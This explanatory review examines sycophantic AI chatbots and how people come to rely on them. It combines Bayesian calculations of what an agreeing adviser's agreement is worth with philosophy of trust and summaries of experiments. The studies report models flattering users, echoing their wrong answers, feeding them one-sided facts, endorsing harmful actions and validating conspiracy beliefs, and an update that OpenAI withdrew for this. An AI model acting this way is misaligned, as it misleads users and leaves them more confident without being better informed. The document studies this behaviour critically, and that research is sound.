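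The usual measures leave out a large share of errors, but the AI didn't necessarily cause them. Many doctors would have kept the same diagnosis without it. The dermatologists who judged skin lesions stayed wrong in 543 of the 546 cases where the AI made the same mistake, but they also stayed wrong in 90% of cases where it correctly contradicted them. False confirmations accounted for 29% of their final errors. Such shares depend heavily on how often the AI is wrong on the same cases as the doctor, so they are a poor measure of how persuasive its agreement is.

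Checking behaviour is more revealing. Rosenbacke (2024), in *Heuristics and Errors in XAI-Augmented Clinical Decision-Making*, reports that an AI's confirmation of a wrong diagnosis kept doctors from looking for alternative information. A record of diagnoses can't show this effect, since the diagnosis is the same before and after. Similarly, Daniel's opinion of the boiler didn't change, but he no longer saw any need for the engineer.

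*AI and XAI second opinion* (2025) recommends that physicians make their own decision before consulting an AI. This can't prevent false confirmation, in which the AI agrees with a wrong conclusion the doctor has already reached. Deciding first also doesn't make a chatbot's advice independent, because the chatbot may echo a diagnosis that the doctor includes in the question.

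## What would considered reliance on an agreeable assistant look like?

Someone who knows that a chatbot tends to agree with them should still give its agreement some weight, but less the more likely the chatbot was to agree even if they were wrong. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how much less, so researchers can use it as a standard for judging what people actually do.

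### What is agreement worth?

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the user has a 60% chance of being right. An adviser repeats the user's answer with probability *s*. Otherwise it answers independently, with probability *a* of being right.

If the user is right, the adviser agrees whenever it echoes, and also whenever it answers independently and gets the question right. The chance of agreement is then s + (1 − s)a. If the user is wrong, the adviser agrees whenever it echoes, and also whenever it makes the same mistake independently, which gives s + (1 − s)(1 − a). By Bayes' rule, agreement multiplies the odds that the user is right by the ratio of the two:

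[s + (1 − s)a] / [s + (1 − s)(1 − a)]

The user's initial odds of being right are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, or 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. If the adviser is right 80% of the time and never echoes the user, its agreement multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The odds become 6, so the user's belief rises to 6/7, or 0.86. If the adviser echoes the user half the time, the multiplier is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and the belief rises to 0.69. If it always echoes the user, the multiplier is 1 and the user learns nothing from its agreement.

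An adviser that disagrees with the user can't have been echoing them. The chance of disagreement is (1 − s)(1 − a) if the user is right and (1 − s)a if the user is wrong. The (1 − s) cancels out of the ratio of these chances, so at any *s* below 1, disagreement is as informative as it would be from an adviser that never echoes.

| Chance of echoing (*s*) | Agreement multiplies the odds by | Belief after agreement | Belief after disagreement |
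|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.60 | Never happens |

Making the adviser more capable doesn't solve the problem. Even if its independent answers were always right, its agreement would multiply the odds that the user is right by only 1/s, where s is how often it echoes the user. If it echoes the user half the time, its agreement would justify a belief of only 0.75, compared with 0.86 for an honest but fallible adviser.

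The calculation assumes that there are only two answers, that the adviser's own errors are independent of the user's, that it echoes right and wrong answers equally often, and that the user knows both *a* and *s*. All of these assumptions can fail with real chatbots. With four possible answers, two independent parties rarely make the same mistake, so agreement from an adviser that never echoes would multiply the odds by 12 instead of 4. But if the adviser echoes half the time, the multiplier would rise only from 1.5 to 1.7. If the chatbot has learned the same popular misconceptions as the user, its agreement is weaker evidence than the formula implies. If it echoes mainly when it is unsure of its own answer, its disagreement is stronger evidence.

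Users rarely know *s*, but they could estimate it by asking each question both ways in separate conversations. Batista and Griffiths (2026) point out in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that a chatbot is likely to affirm both a user who wonders whether films are getting longer and one who wonders whether they are getting shorter. If the chatbot's own view is the same in both conversations, it will always agree with one version, and with the other only when it echoes the user. The share of questions on which it agrees with both versions is therefore an estimate of *s*.

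### Four signs

Considered reliance on an assistant like this should have four features:

- It tracks the accuracy of the adviser's own judgment.
- It discounts agreement that was likely anyway, but not disagreement.
- It includes checking where a check is worth the trouble.
- It survives learning how the assistant produced the advice.

A person who accurately tracks how often an adviser is right can still trust its agreement too much and its disagreement too little. Suppose our hotel reviewer tells the half-echoing adviser their view of every review, and later tallies how often it was right. The tally will come to 70%, although the adviser's independent answers are right 80% of the time. If the reviewer then treats it as an ordinary adviser with 70% accuracy, they will be 78% sure of an answer it confirms, when they should be 69% sure. When it contradicts them, they will think it has a 61%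 chance of being right, when the chance is actually 73%.

If people pay attention to an adviser's accuracy, this should also show mainly in how they respond when it disagrees with them. Suppose the accuracy of the adviser's independent answers improves from 60% to 90%, while it still echoes the reviewer half the time. After agreement, the reviewer's belief in their own answer should be 0.72 instead of 0.63, a difference that would be hard to detect in an experiment. After disagreement, it should be 0.14 instead of 0.50.

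Philosophers who write about deference have a related test. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, argues that it can be rational to believe something on another's authority, and that the authority's belief then replaces one's own reasons instead of being added to them. A person can be justified in deferring if they conscientiously judge that doing so is more likely to lead to the truth than working the matter out alone. Baril, in a review of Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority*, describes a further condition called *content-independence*, which requires that if the authority had believed the opposite, the person deferring would have had reason to believe the opposite too. Zagzebski applies this even to thermometers and satellite navigation.

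Daniel fails this condition because he was prepared to accept only the answer he already held, and wouldn't have followed a recommendation to repair the boiler.

*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) objects that Zagzebski's idea that authority replaces one's own reasons gives problematic results when adviser and user agree, and the example above shows why. If the reviewer drops their own reasons and adopts the honest adviser's answer, they will be 80% sure of it whether or not it matches their own answer. Bayes' rule gives 86% when the two match and 73% when they don't, because the reviewer's own judgment is also evidence. Replacement would be much worse with an adviser that always echoes the reviewer. The reviewer would swap their own reasons for a repetition of their own opinion, and might then hold it with more confidence.

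### Does trusting mean not checking?

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on what it costs, what a mistake would cost, and how likely a mistake is. Suppose Daniel thinks he needs a new boiler, and there is a 60% chance he is right. The engineer would charge £200 to find out for certain, and replacing a boiler that could have been repaired would waste £1,000.

Without advice, Daniel's expected loss from going ahead unchecked is £400 (40% of £1,000), so the engineer is worth the fee. If an honest adviser with 80% accuracy agrees with him, the expected loss falls to £143, and he can sensibly cancel. If the adviser echoes him half the time, its agreement reduces the expected loss only to £308, and he should keep the appointment. Cancelling the engineer is therefore not in itself a sign of over-reliance, because it would have been a good decision with an independent adviser.

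Some philosophers would object to treating checking as a sign of good trust. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen holds that to trust a source is to take an unquestioning attitude toward what it provides. A novice climber who keeps testing the rope relies on it but doesn't yet trust it, while an experienced climber gives it no thought and can concentrate on the climb. Nguyen considers this unquestioning attitude a sensible strategy for people with limited attention, who can't reconsider everything. If Nguyen is right, a person who checks every answer from a chatbot isn't showing considered trust, because they don't trust it.

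Nguyen's account can be reconciled with the four signs. The climber may have decided to trust the rope because it held many times before, and could question it again given a strong enough reason. People can also question a source in general while accepting what it tells them on particular occasions, just as someone who studies the failings of memory may not doubt what she remembers having for breakfast. Ruth checked twenty answers and then stopped. A researcher who counted only her checks on the boiler question would find none and might put her in the same group as Daniel. Ruth and Daniel differ in what they did earlier and in what would make them start checking again.

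Keren's *Trust and Belief* puts more emphasis on the grounds for not checking. In Keren's account, a trusting person sees themselves as having reasons against taking certain precautions, and they have these reasons because they believe the other party is trustworthy. Someone who skips a check can then be asked what supports that belief. Ruth could mention the seventeen answers that turned out to be right, but Daniel could mention only that the chatbot had agreed with him, which is weak support if it agrees with most people.

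Not every precaution conflicts with trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* distinguishes between guarding against a betrayal and limiting the damage if one occurs. Parents who lend a teenager the car can buy extra insurance and still trust their child, but probably not if they secretly follow the car. By analogy, someone who makes a backup before running code a chatbot wrote may trust the chatbot as much as someone who doesn't. Researchers who count every precaution as a check would miss this difference.

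The philosopher Annette Baier adds in *Trust* (1991) that trusting someone involves being willing "to delay the accounting for a while". This works well if the accounting eventually happens. Ruth learned from the tradesman whether the chatbot had been right about her earlier repairs, but once Daniel scraps his old boiler, he may never find out whether a cheap part would have fixed it. Checking beforehand matters most for decisions like his, where experience won't correct the mistake.

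### More confident and no wiser

Batista and Griffiths show that even a perfectly rational learner would fail to discount a chatbot's agreement if they didn't know how the chatbot chose its evidence, so people who make this mistake aren't necessarily lazy or vain.

In one model, a learner forms a hypothesis from some initial data, tells a chatbot about it, and receives a new piece of data. An honest chatbot draws this data from the real world, while a sycophantic one draws it from the world as it would be if the learner's hypothesis were true. The learner assumes the data comes from the real world and updates their beliefs accordingly.

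In one example, a bag of coloured balls is either 80% red or 80% blue, and each of many learners thinks there is a 60% chance that it is mostly red. Hearing that someone drew a red ball should raise that estimate to 86%, and hearing blue should lower it to 27%. If the bag is mostly red, an honest chatbot reports red to 80% of the learners, and their average estimate rises to 74%, closer to the truth.

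The sycophantic chatbot first asks each learner what they think. Batista and Griffiths assume that people state a hypothesis with a probability equal to their confidence in it, so among learners who are 60% confident that the bag is mostly red, 60% say it is mostly red and 40% say it is mostly blue. The chatbot then reports a colour drawn from the bag each learner described, so 56% hear red and 44% hear blue. Their average confidence that the bag is mostly red is then 0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.273 = 0.60, the same as before. This holds whichever bag is real, because the chatbot's reports don't depend on the real bag.

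Individual learners still change their minds a great deal. Someone who keeps saying the bag is mostly blue will hear blue about four times in five, and will soon be almost certain. As a group, the learners have gained nothing, but many are now sure of their answer.

Batista and Griffiths tested this idea by giving 557 online participants a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. Most people guess something too specific, such as "even numbers that go up by two". The actual rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants stated their hypothesis and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Before the second and third rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. The researchers randomly varied the chatbot's instructions.

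| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed even-number sequences from a preset random list | 29.5% |
| Showed sequences that broke the participant's hypothesis, such as 2-8-14 | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Showed sequences that fitted the hypothesis, such as 8-10-12 | 8.4% |
| Ran the game with no special instructions | 5.9% |

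Participants who saw sequences that fitted their hypothesis became 9.5 points more confident between the first and last rounds. Those who used the ordinary chatbot became 5.4 points more confident, even though about 94% of them had the wrong rule. Confidence fell by 20.6 points among those whose hypothesis the chatbot contradicted and by 56.8 points among those who saw random sequences. Most people in the random group also failed to find the rule, but they had become much less sure of their wrong answers.

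The participants' growing confidence made sense given what they knew. If the rule allowed any even numbers up to 20, fewer than one random sequence in a hundred would go up by two each time. Another such sequence would therefore be excellent evidence for the narrower rule if the chatbot had picked it at random, but no evidence if the chatbot had picked it to fit that rule. Fact-checking the chatbot would not have helped these participants, because every sequence they saw was an example of the actual rule.

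The difference between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot is large and unlikely to be due to chance, but the other comparisons are less secure. Batista and Griffiths predicted that fitting and contradicting sequences would differ in how many people found the rule, but the two did not differ reliably. The paper also reports that the ordinary chatbot was statistically equivalent to the one told to confirm hypotheses. For discovery rates, "equivalent" meant within 11.9 percentage points, which is twice the ordinary chatbot's rate. The result for confidence is more convincing. However, about 16% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw fitting sequences, so dropouts may have distorted that comparison somewhat.

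It's also unclear why the ordinary chatbot behaved as it did. Batista and Griffiths suggest that training on human approval may be responsible, or that the chatbot may have taken a stated hypothesis as a request for examples that fit it. Either way, the user receives evidence that depends on their own guess. The chatbot told to praise people did at least as well as the ordinary one, which suggests that the choice of evidence matters more here than flattery.

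### Would it help to know?

The participants in that experiment didn't know how the chatbot chose its sequences. The fourth sign, surviving disclosure, concerns what happens when people do know. In moral philosophy, Baier (1986) proposed a similar test in *Trust and Antitrust*: a trust relationship is morally decent only if it could survive each party knowing what the other relies on to keep it going. Trust fails this test if, for example, one partner counts on the other being gullible, since learning this would tend to make the other less gullible. A company that kept its customers by having a chatbot agree with them might also fail, if they would value the agreement less once they knew its purpose.

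Baier was concerned with whether relationships between people are decent, not with whether beliefs are well founded. She also thought people can rely on something that lacks goodwill but can't trust it. Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his regular walks, would have been disappointed if he had slept in, but not betrayed. Still, the test applies quite naturally to the grounds for following advice.

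Baier warned that trust "is a fragile plant, which may not endure inspection of its roots", even if the roots were healthy. Nguyen recalls that after another driver hit his car head-on, he thought no worse of the average driver and relied on other drivers just as much, but could no longer do so without worrying. If people trust a chatbot less after a warning about sycophancy, this alone doesn't show that their earlier trust was unfounded, because the warning may just have made them nervous.

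According to the Bayesian calculation, if Daniel had assumed that his chatbot was independent and then learned that it echoes him half the time, his confidence after it agrees should fall from 0.86 to 0.69. His response to its disagreement shouldn't change. Someone who reacts to the warning by distrusting everything the chatbot says is overcorrecting. The calculation doesn't show whether real users come close to the right adjustment.

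Even a perfect adjustment doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between an ideally rational user and a chatbot. The user starts out 50% sure that, say, vaccines are safe. In each round, she voices an opinion that reflects her current belief, and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. It has two new facts to draw on each time, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. With probability π, which plays the same role as *s*, the chatbot gives whatever reply best supports the opinion she just voiced, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

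A user who assumed the chatbot was impartial reached this point significantly more often even when π was only 0.1. When π was 1, she reached it half the time, because her first opinion determined everything that followed. A chatbot that made things up at random did less damage, because random errors tend to cancel out, while sycophantic ones push the user further in the direction she is already leaning.

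Chandra and colleagues then restricted the chatbot to choosing which true fact to mention, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Suppose vaccines are safe and the user says she thinks they are dangerous. An impartial chatbot would give her a fact that supports her fear 40% of the time. A fully sycophantic one can do so whenever at least one of the two facts available to it supports her fear, which is 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), so most of the true facts she hears would support a false belief.

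Finally, Chandra and colleagues told the simulated user everything about the chatbot's strategy except the value of π, which she had to infer from its replies. She did much better, but a chatbot that could invent facts still misled her more often than an impartial one when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, she recognized the sycophancy from the constant agreement and stopped learning from the chatbot. With a chatbot restricted to the truth, her risk of being misled kept rising with π and was higher than with the chatbot that could invent facts. They suspect that selective truth is harder to detect. It also differs less from honest evidence. Under the rules of their simulation, a fact from a fully sycophantic but truthful chatbot should still multiply the odds of the claim it supports by 1.3, compared with 1.5 for a fact from an impartial one.

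The title's claim about ideal reasoners needs qualifying, because disclosure removes most of the danger for them. A rational user with a correct model of the chatbot will be wrong about at most one in a hundred of the things she is 99% sure of. Averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considered possible, she will therefore end up deluded in at most about 1% of conversations, compared with up to half for a user who suspected nothing. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very small increase in risk would affect many people when a chatbot has a billion users, and that real people reason less well than the simulated user.

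The simulation also shows a limit to what the four signs can establish. The informed user has every feature of considered reliance that the model can represent, yet she still occasionally becomes certain of something false. A researcher who followed one of those conversations would see her grow more confident in a mistake as the chatbot agreed with her, and could easily conclude that she was relying on it blindly. To find out whether she was, the researcher would have to change the chatbot's accuracy or its tendency to agree, and see whether her reliance changed with it.

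## Does an agreeable assistant win trust it has not earned?

An agreeable assistant often wins trust it has not earned, but how much depends on what researchers compare it with. Several teams have varied how agreeable an assistant is, then asked people how much they trusted it and whether they would use it again. People generally trust an assistant that sides with them more than one that criticises them. Compared with a neutral assistant, an agreeable one mostly makes people feel better understood. Ordinary chatbots already agree a good deal, so making them more agreeable may not increase trust further, and obvious flattery can reduce it.

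### How often do chatbots take the user's side?

The most thorough of these studies, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026), first measured how often 11 language models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. The researchers used 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, 6,560 statements describing harmful actions (such as forging a former supervisor's signature), and 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong.

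The paper's headline result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but the figure is almost certainly in percentage points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* presented it as a relative increase, telling readers that a chatbot is "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm their point of view. On the requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average difference from that baseline was 48. The models' rate would be 87% if that difference is in percentage points, but only 58% if it is a relative increase.

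The chart for the Reddit posts shows that the 49% is a difference in percentage points. It labels the models' results in the same way, as differences from the human baseline, but that baseline is 0%, and nothing can be 51% more than zero in relative terms. The 49 is probably the average of the three datasets' results, which were 48, 51 and 47. So on ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed the user more than twice as often as humans did, a much bigger difference than "49% more often" suggests.

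Two details make the other results less dramatic. The human baseline on the Reddit posts is zero only because the researchers selected posts where the verdict went against the poster, and some individual readers presumably sided with the poster. For the other two datasets, the rates cover only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the action. The typical model gave 1,432 such replies to the 6,560 harmful statements, so an endorsement rate of 47% means roughly one in ten of all its replies endorsed the harmful action outright.

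### Three experiments on personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma adapted from a Reddit post whose author the community had blamed. They read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done, and wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or didn't.

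The table gives the estimated effect of receiving support instead of criticism, on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Imagined conflict, style varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
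| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also apologised or admitted fault less often after supportive replies, doing so in 50% of their messages to the other person, compared with about 75% after critical replies. Supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so participants received a narrower account of the conflict as well as a favourable verdict.

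In the imagined conflicts, people gave more trust to the adviser that was wrong by the community's standard. In the real conflicts, it is harder to tell which adviser was wrong, because the researchers had only the participant's side. Some participants may have been right, and the chatbot that supported them may have deserved their trust.

Participants often described the agreeing chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that varied the source, the researchers also measured how objective participants thought the adviser was. The more objective they thought it was, the more its support strengthened their belief that they were right and reduced their willingness to make amends. We would expect this if people treat a repetition of their own view as an independent opinion. But participants could judge the adviser's objectivity only after reading its reply, so some may have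 called it objective because it had convinced them.

In the same experiment, labelling advice as AI-generated made people trust it less but did not noticeably reduce its influence. Participants who thought an AI had written the reply rated its integrity 1.09 points lower, and its ability 0.56 points lower, than those who thought a person had. The reply affected both groups' views of the conflict about equally.

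### Rewarding agreement or punishing criticism?

A person can reasonably trust an adviser somewhat more for agreeing with them if they have no reason to suspect that it is mirroring their views. Suppose a woman is 80% sure she was right in a quarrel. She thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be a good judge of quarrels, right 90% of the time, or a poor one, right half the time. A good judge would agree with her 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and a poor one 50% of the time, so agreement is some evidence that the chatbot is a good judge.

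If the chatbot agrees with her, the chance that it is a good judge rises from 50% to 60% (0.74 / 1.24). If it disagrees, the chance falls to 34% (0.26 / 0.76). Disagreement changes her opinion of the chatbot more because she expected it to agree. But if it would have agreed with her whatever had happened, its agreement is no evidence of good judgment. She should then stay at 50%, and the extra 10 points are unearned trust.

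In this example, the woman trusts an agreeing chatbot 26 points more than a disagreeing one, but agreement accounts for only 10 of those points. Cheng and colleagues compared support only with disapproval, so they can't tell how much agreement raised trust and how much criticism lowered it. They had considered neutral replies, but found that people often took these as approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* does include a neutral comparison. Its five studies, with 3,075 people, compared a version of GPT-4o that actively affirmed the user's views with a neutral version. To make the neutral version, the researchers ran each reply through the model again to remove validating language. Two of the studies added a version that challenged the user.

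The researchers asked 228 people what they wanted when discussing a personal problem. People wanted understanding and validation more from friends and family than from an AI, but valued practical advice about equally from both. Another 391 people discussed a problem with either the agreeable or the neutral assistant. They rated the agreeable one higher for validation, by 0.73 standard deviations, and for understanding, by 0.54, but rated the two nearly the same for practical advice and new perspectives.

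In a study of 592 people, those who had talked to the agreeable assistant were more likely to feel that they had discussed their problem enough. They also expected that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them. Both effects were small (0.26 and 0.18 standard deviations), but the first resembles what happened to Daniel, who cancelled a second opinion because the chatbot had approved his plan.

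The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it, often about something unwise they had done or were considering, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Participants generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those with the agreeable assistant than among those with the neutral one. Users of the agreeable assistant also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice, although they were not significantly more certain of their own views. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 points compared with 5.70) but spent no less time with other people.

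Finally, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the agreeable assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging assistant were more likely to praise its advice as objective.

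Some of this trust is earned. If someone wants a patient listener and the assistant makes them feel understood, it has done what they wanted. But people in the three-week study were also more willing to act on the agreeable assistant's advice, and feeling understood is a poor reason to think that advice is correct.

In an additional study of 1,099 people, the same team found that one conversation with the agreeable assistant did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral assistant. Some of the effects Cheng and colleagues found in their experiments on personal conflicts may therefore have come from a critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. The two teams measured different things, though, so the results don't directly conflict.

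### One-sided facts and pleasant validation

Political opinions are a harder test, since people usually know that others disagree with them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how they worked. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. The chatbot discussed gun control with instructions to validate their views, instructions to question them, or no special instructions. A control group talked with it about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

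People preferred chatbots that validated their opinions to ones that questioned them. Brief conversations with a validating chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a questioning chatbot had the opposite effect. People also considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the questioning ones highly biased. They were partly right about the questioning chatbots, which were instructed to challenge whatever people said, but a chatbot that supports whatever people say isn't impartial either.

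The third experiment, with GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, tested the effects of facts and validation separately, although the two usually come together. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the participant's position, while others validated or disagreed with it without giving facts. One-sided facts were the main reason opinions became more extreme and certain, whereas validation was the main reason for people's enjoyment.

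This matters for measurement because it suggests that a chatbot can influence people through one feature and win their approval through another. If a company removed the compliments but left the selective facts, the chatbot's ratings might fall while it still influenced users' opinions about as much as before.

### When agreement looks like flattery

People sometimes notice that an assistant is trying to please them. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Every conversation began with a balanced overview. The chatbot then either shifted towards the participant's opinion or kept presenting both sides. Its manner was either complimentary or neutral. Participants rated how authentic it seemed on a seven-point scale.

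| Manner | Shifted towards the user | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with participants made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic but the neutral one seem more authentic. In the study's statistical model, these differences in perceived authenticity led to corresponding differences in trust. Twenty-six people who used the agreeing, complimentary chatbot expressed scepticism about it, and one compared it to a "yes man". Agreement from the neutral chatbot was easier to mistake for a considered verdict. One participant noticed the chatbot agreeing but attributed this to their own good points rather than to its programming.

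The contrast between the complimentary and neutral chatbots is striking because participants barely noticed the difference in manner. They rated the complimentary version 4.97 for how warm, friendly and complimentary it was, and the neutral version 4.81. The statistical evidence for the effect on authenticity was also only moderate, so the finding needs to be replicated. But whichever manner the chatbot used, agreement made people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws, and this was associated with greater trust in its competence. A complimentary chatbot that agrees may therefore gain trust in one way while losing it in another.

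Cheng and colleagues found weak evidence of the same pattern. When the reply had a warm, human-like style, agreement increased trust in the adviser's integrity by 0.57 points less, which cancels most of the 0.61-point gain in the table. But the warm style did not significantly change how much the reply affected people's view of the conflict. Making flattery more obvious may lower trust without reducing its effect on people's judgment.

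In an early experiment on factual questions, people trusted a chatbot less when it was designed to agree with them. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three questions with known answers, such as the month in which Napoleon died. For each question, they gave a first answer, could consult a chatbot, and then gave a final answer. Using the chatbot was compulsory only for the first question. Half had the standard ChatGPT and half had a version designed to agree with them. In the standard group, 47 of 50 people used the chatbot and followed its answer every time, compared with 29 of 50 in the group with the agreeable version.

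Unlike most of this research, the experiment measured behaviour. But following an agreeable chatbot mostly means keeping one's own answer, so some of those 29 people may have ignored it completely. Sixteen of them never learned the correct answers, and 15 of these 16 said the chatbot was unreliable or inaccurate, even though the experiment had counted them as showing trust.

Other features of the design probably exaggerated the loss of trust. Carro acknowledges that the chatbot's agreement was extreme. The experiment also excluded 70 people, some because they had not followed instructions and others because the agreeable chatbot had malfunctioned and given accurate answers. Removing these malfunctions from only one group makes the agreeable chatbot look worse than it was.

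In the questionnaires, trust in the agreeable chatbot fell significantly only among the half of its users who saw the correct answer after each question. The groups were too small to prove that feedback made the difference. If it did, that would help explain why agreement lowered trust here but raised it in conversations about quarrels and politics, where nobody reveals the right answer.

### Does more agreement earn more trust?

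These experiments mostly compare extremes, while most people use a chatbot with its ordinary settings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. One, which they called objective, required it to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. Two others made it mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the last did not specify a personality.

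The four versions each got 53% to 54% of the questions right on a test of general knowledge. But when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up right on 81.9% of questions, the default on 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic one on 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one on 8.7%.

Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, the objective version scored 3.73 for trust and the default scored 4.26. People also found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default for trust, respect or satisfaction.

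The default's extra agreeableness may have raised trust by about half a point, but Naveed and Fain detected no further gain from additional sycophancy. One explanation is that the default already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on three standard tests, so the sycophantic versions had little room to agree more. The trust scale also leaves limited room above 4.26, and with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small increase.

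People rated the chatbots after discussing contested opinions and never saw the test on which the objective version did much better, so their ratings don't show that they preferred an inaccurate assistant. The objective version's instructions also affected how it expressed disagreement, so people may have disliked its manner more than its independence. In a separate study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and their final drafts were about equally good whichever version they used.

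### Why approval cannot separate the two kinds of reliance

Ruth and Daniel might both have clicked the thumbs-up button after their conversations about boilers. Ruth would have been approving an answer from a source she had tested, while Daniel would have been approving one that matched what he already thought. The company would record both as satisfied users. Their clicks couldn't reflect whether the new boiler was necessary, because nobody could have known that yet.

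Users' approval of an agreeable model can mislead its developer, as it did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Before release, the company tried the update on a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those of other users. The results were positive. The update also did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it liked it.

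Within two days of the full release, OpenAI had concluded that the model was behaving badly. Besides flattering people, the update had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company got no warning from early users, who approved of the model, although a few people who examined its behaviour directly had noticed something wrong. OpenAI did not report what the early users did with the model's advice, so the episode doesn't prove that they relied on it for bad reasons.

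Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a much larger set of conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, they used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation will give someone false beliefs, replace their own value judgments, or lead them to act against their values. Serious cases were rare. Anthropic, which makes Claude and carried out much of the research, estimates that about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In these cases, Claude more often validated what the user already believed than invented facts, which it seldom did. For example, it confirmed that ordinary coincidences were evidence of a plot.

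The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of risk. Approval fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted on a value judgment or a message that wasn't really their own, but it stayed above average when people appeared to have adopted a false belief.

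That reversal suggests that people approve of being agreed with until they face the consequences, and keep approving if they never discover the mistake. But it partly reflects how the researchers identified these cases. They often recognised harmful actions by the user's regret, such as a complaint that a message the user had sent "wasn't me", and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to rate it highly. They recognised false beliefs partly by grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and grateful users are likely to give a thumbs-up.

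The ratings also can't show that disempowerment potential *caused* the approval. Only some users leave ratings, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more balanced reply. Still, Sharma and colleagues reasonably argue that users should have given lower ratings if they noticed and disliked these risks. A developer therefore can't conclude from a high rating that users have good grounds for relying on the assistant.

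### More trust, but more mistakes?

Most of these experiments measured only ratings, attitudes or intentions. They show that agreement can make people trust an assistant, want to return to it, and feel surer of themselves, but not how often those people would later follow its wrong advice. The aviation and medical studies measured that by planting mistakes. Carro recorded whether people followed the chatbot, but couldn't distinguish following it from ignoring it.

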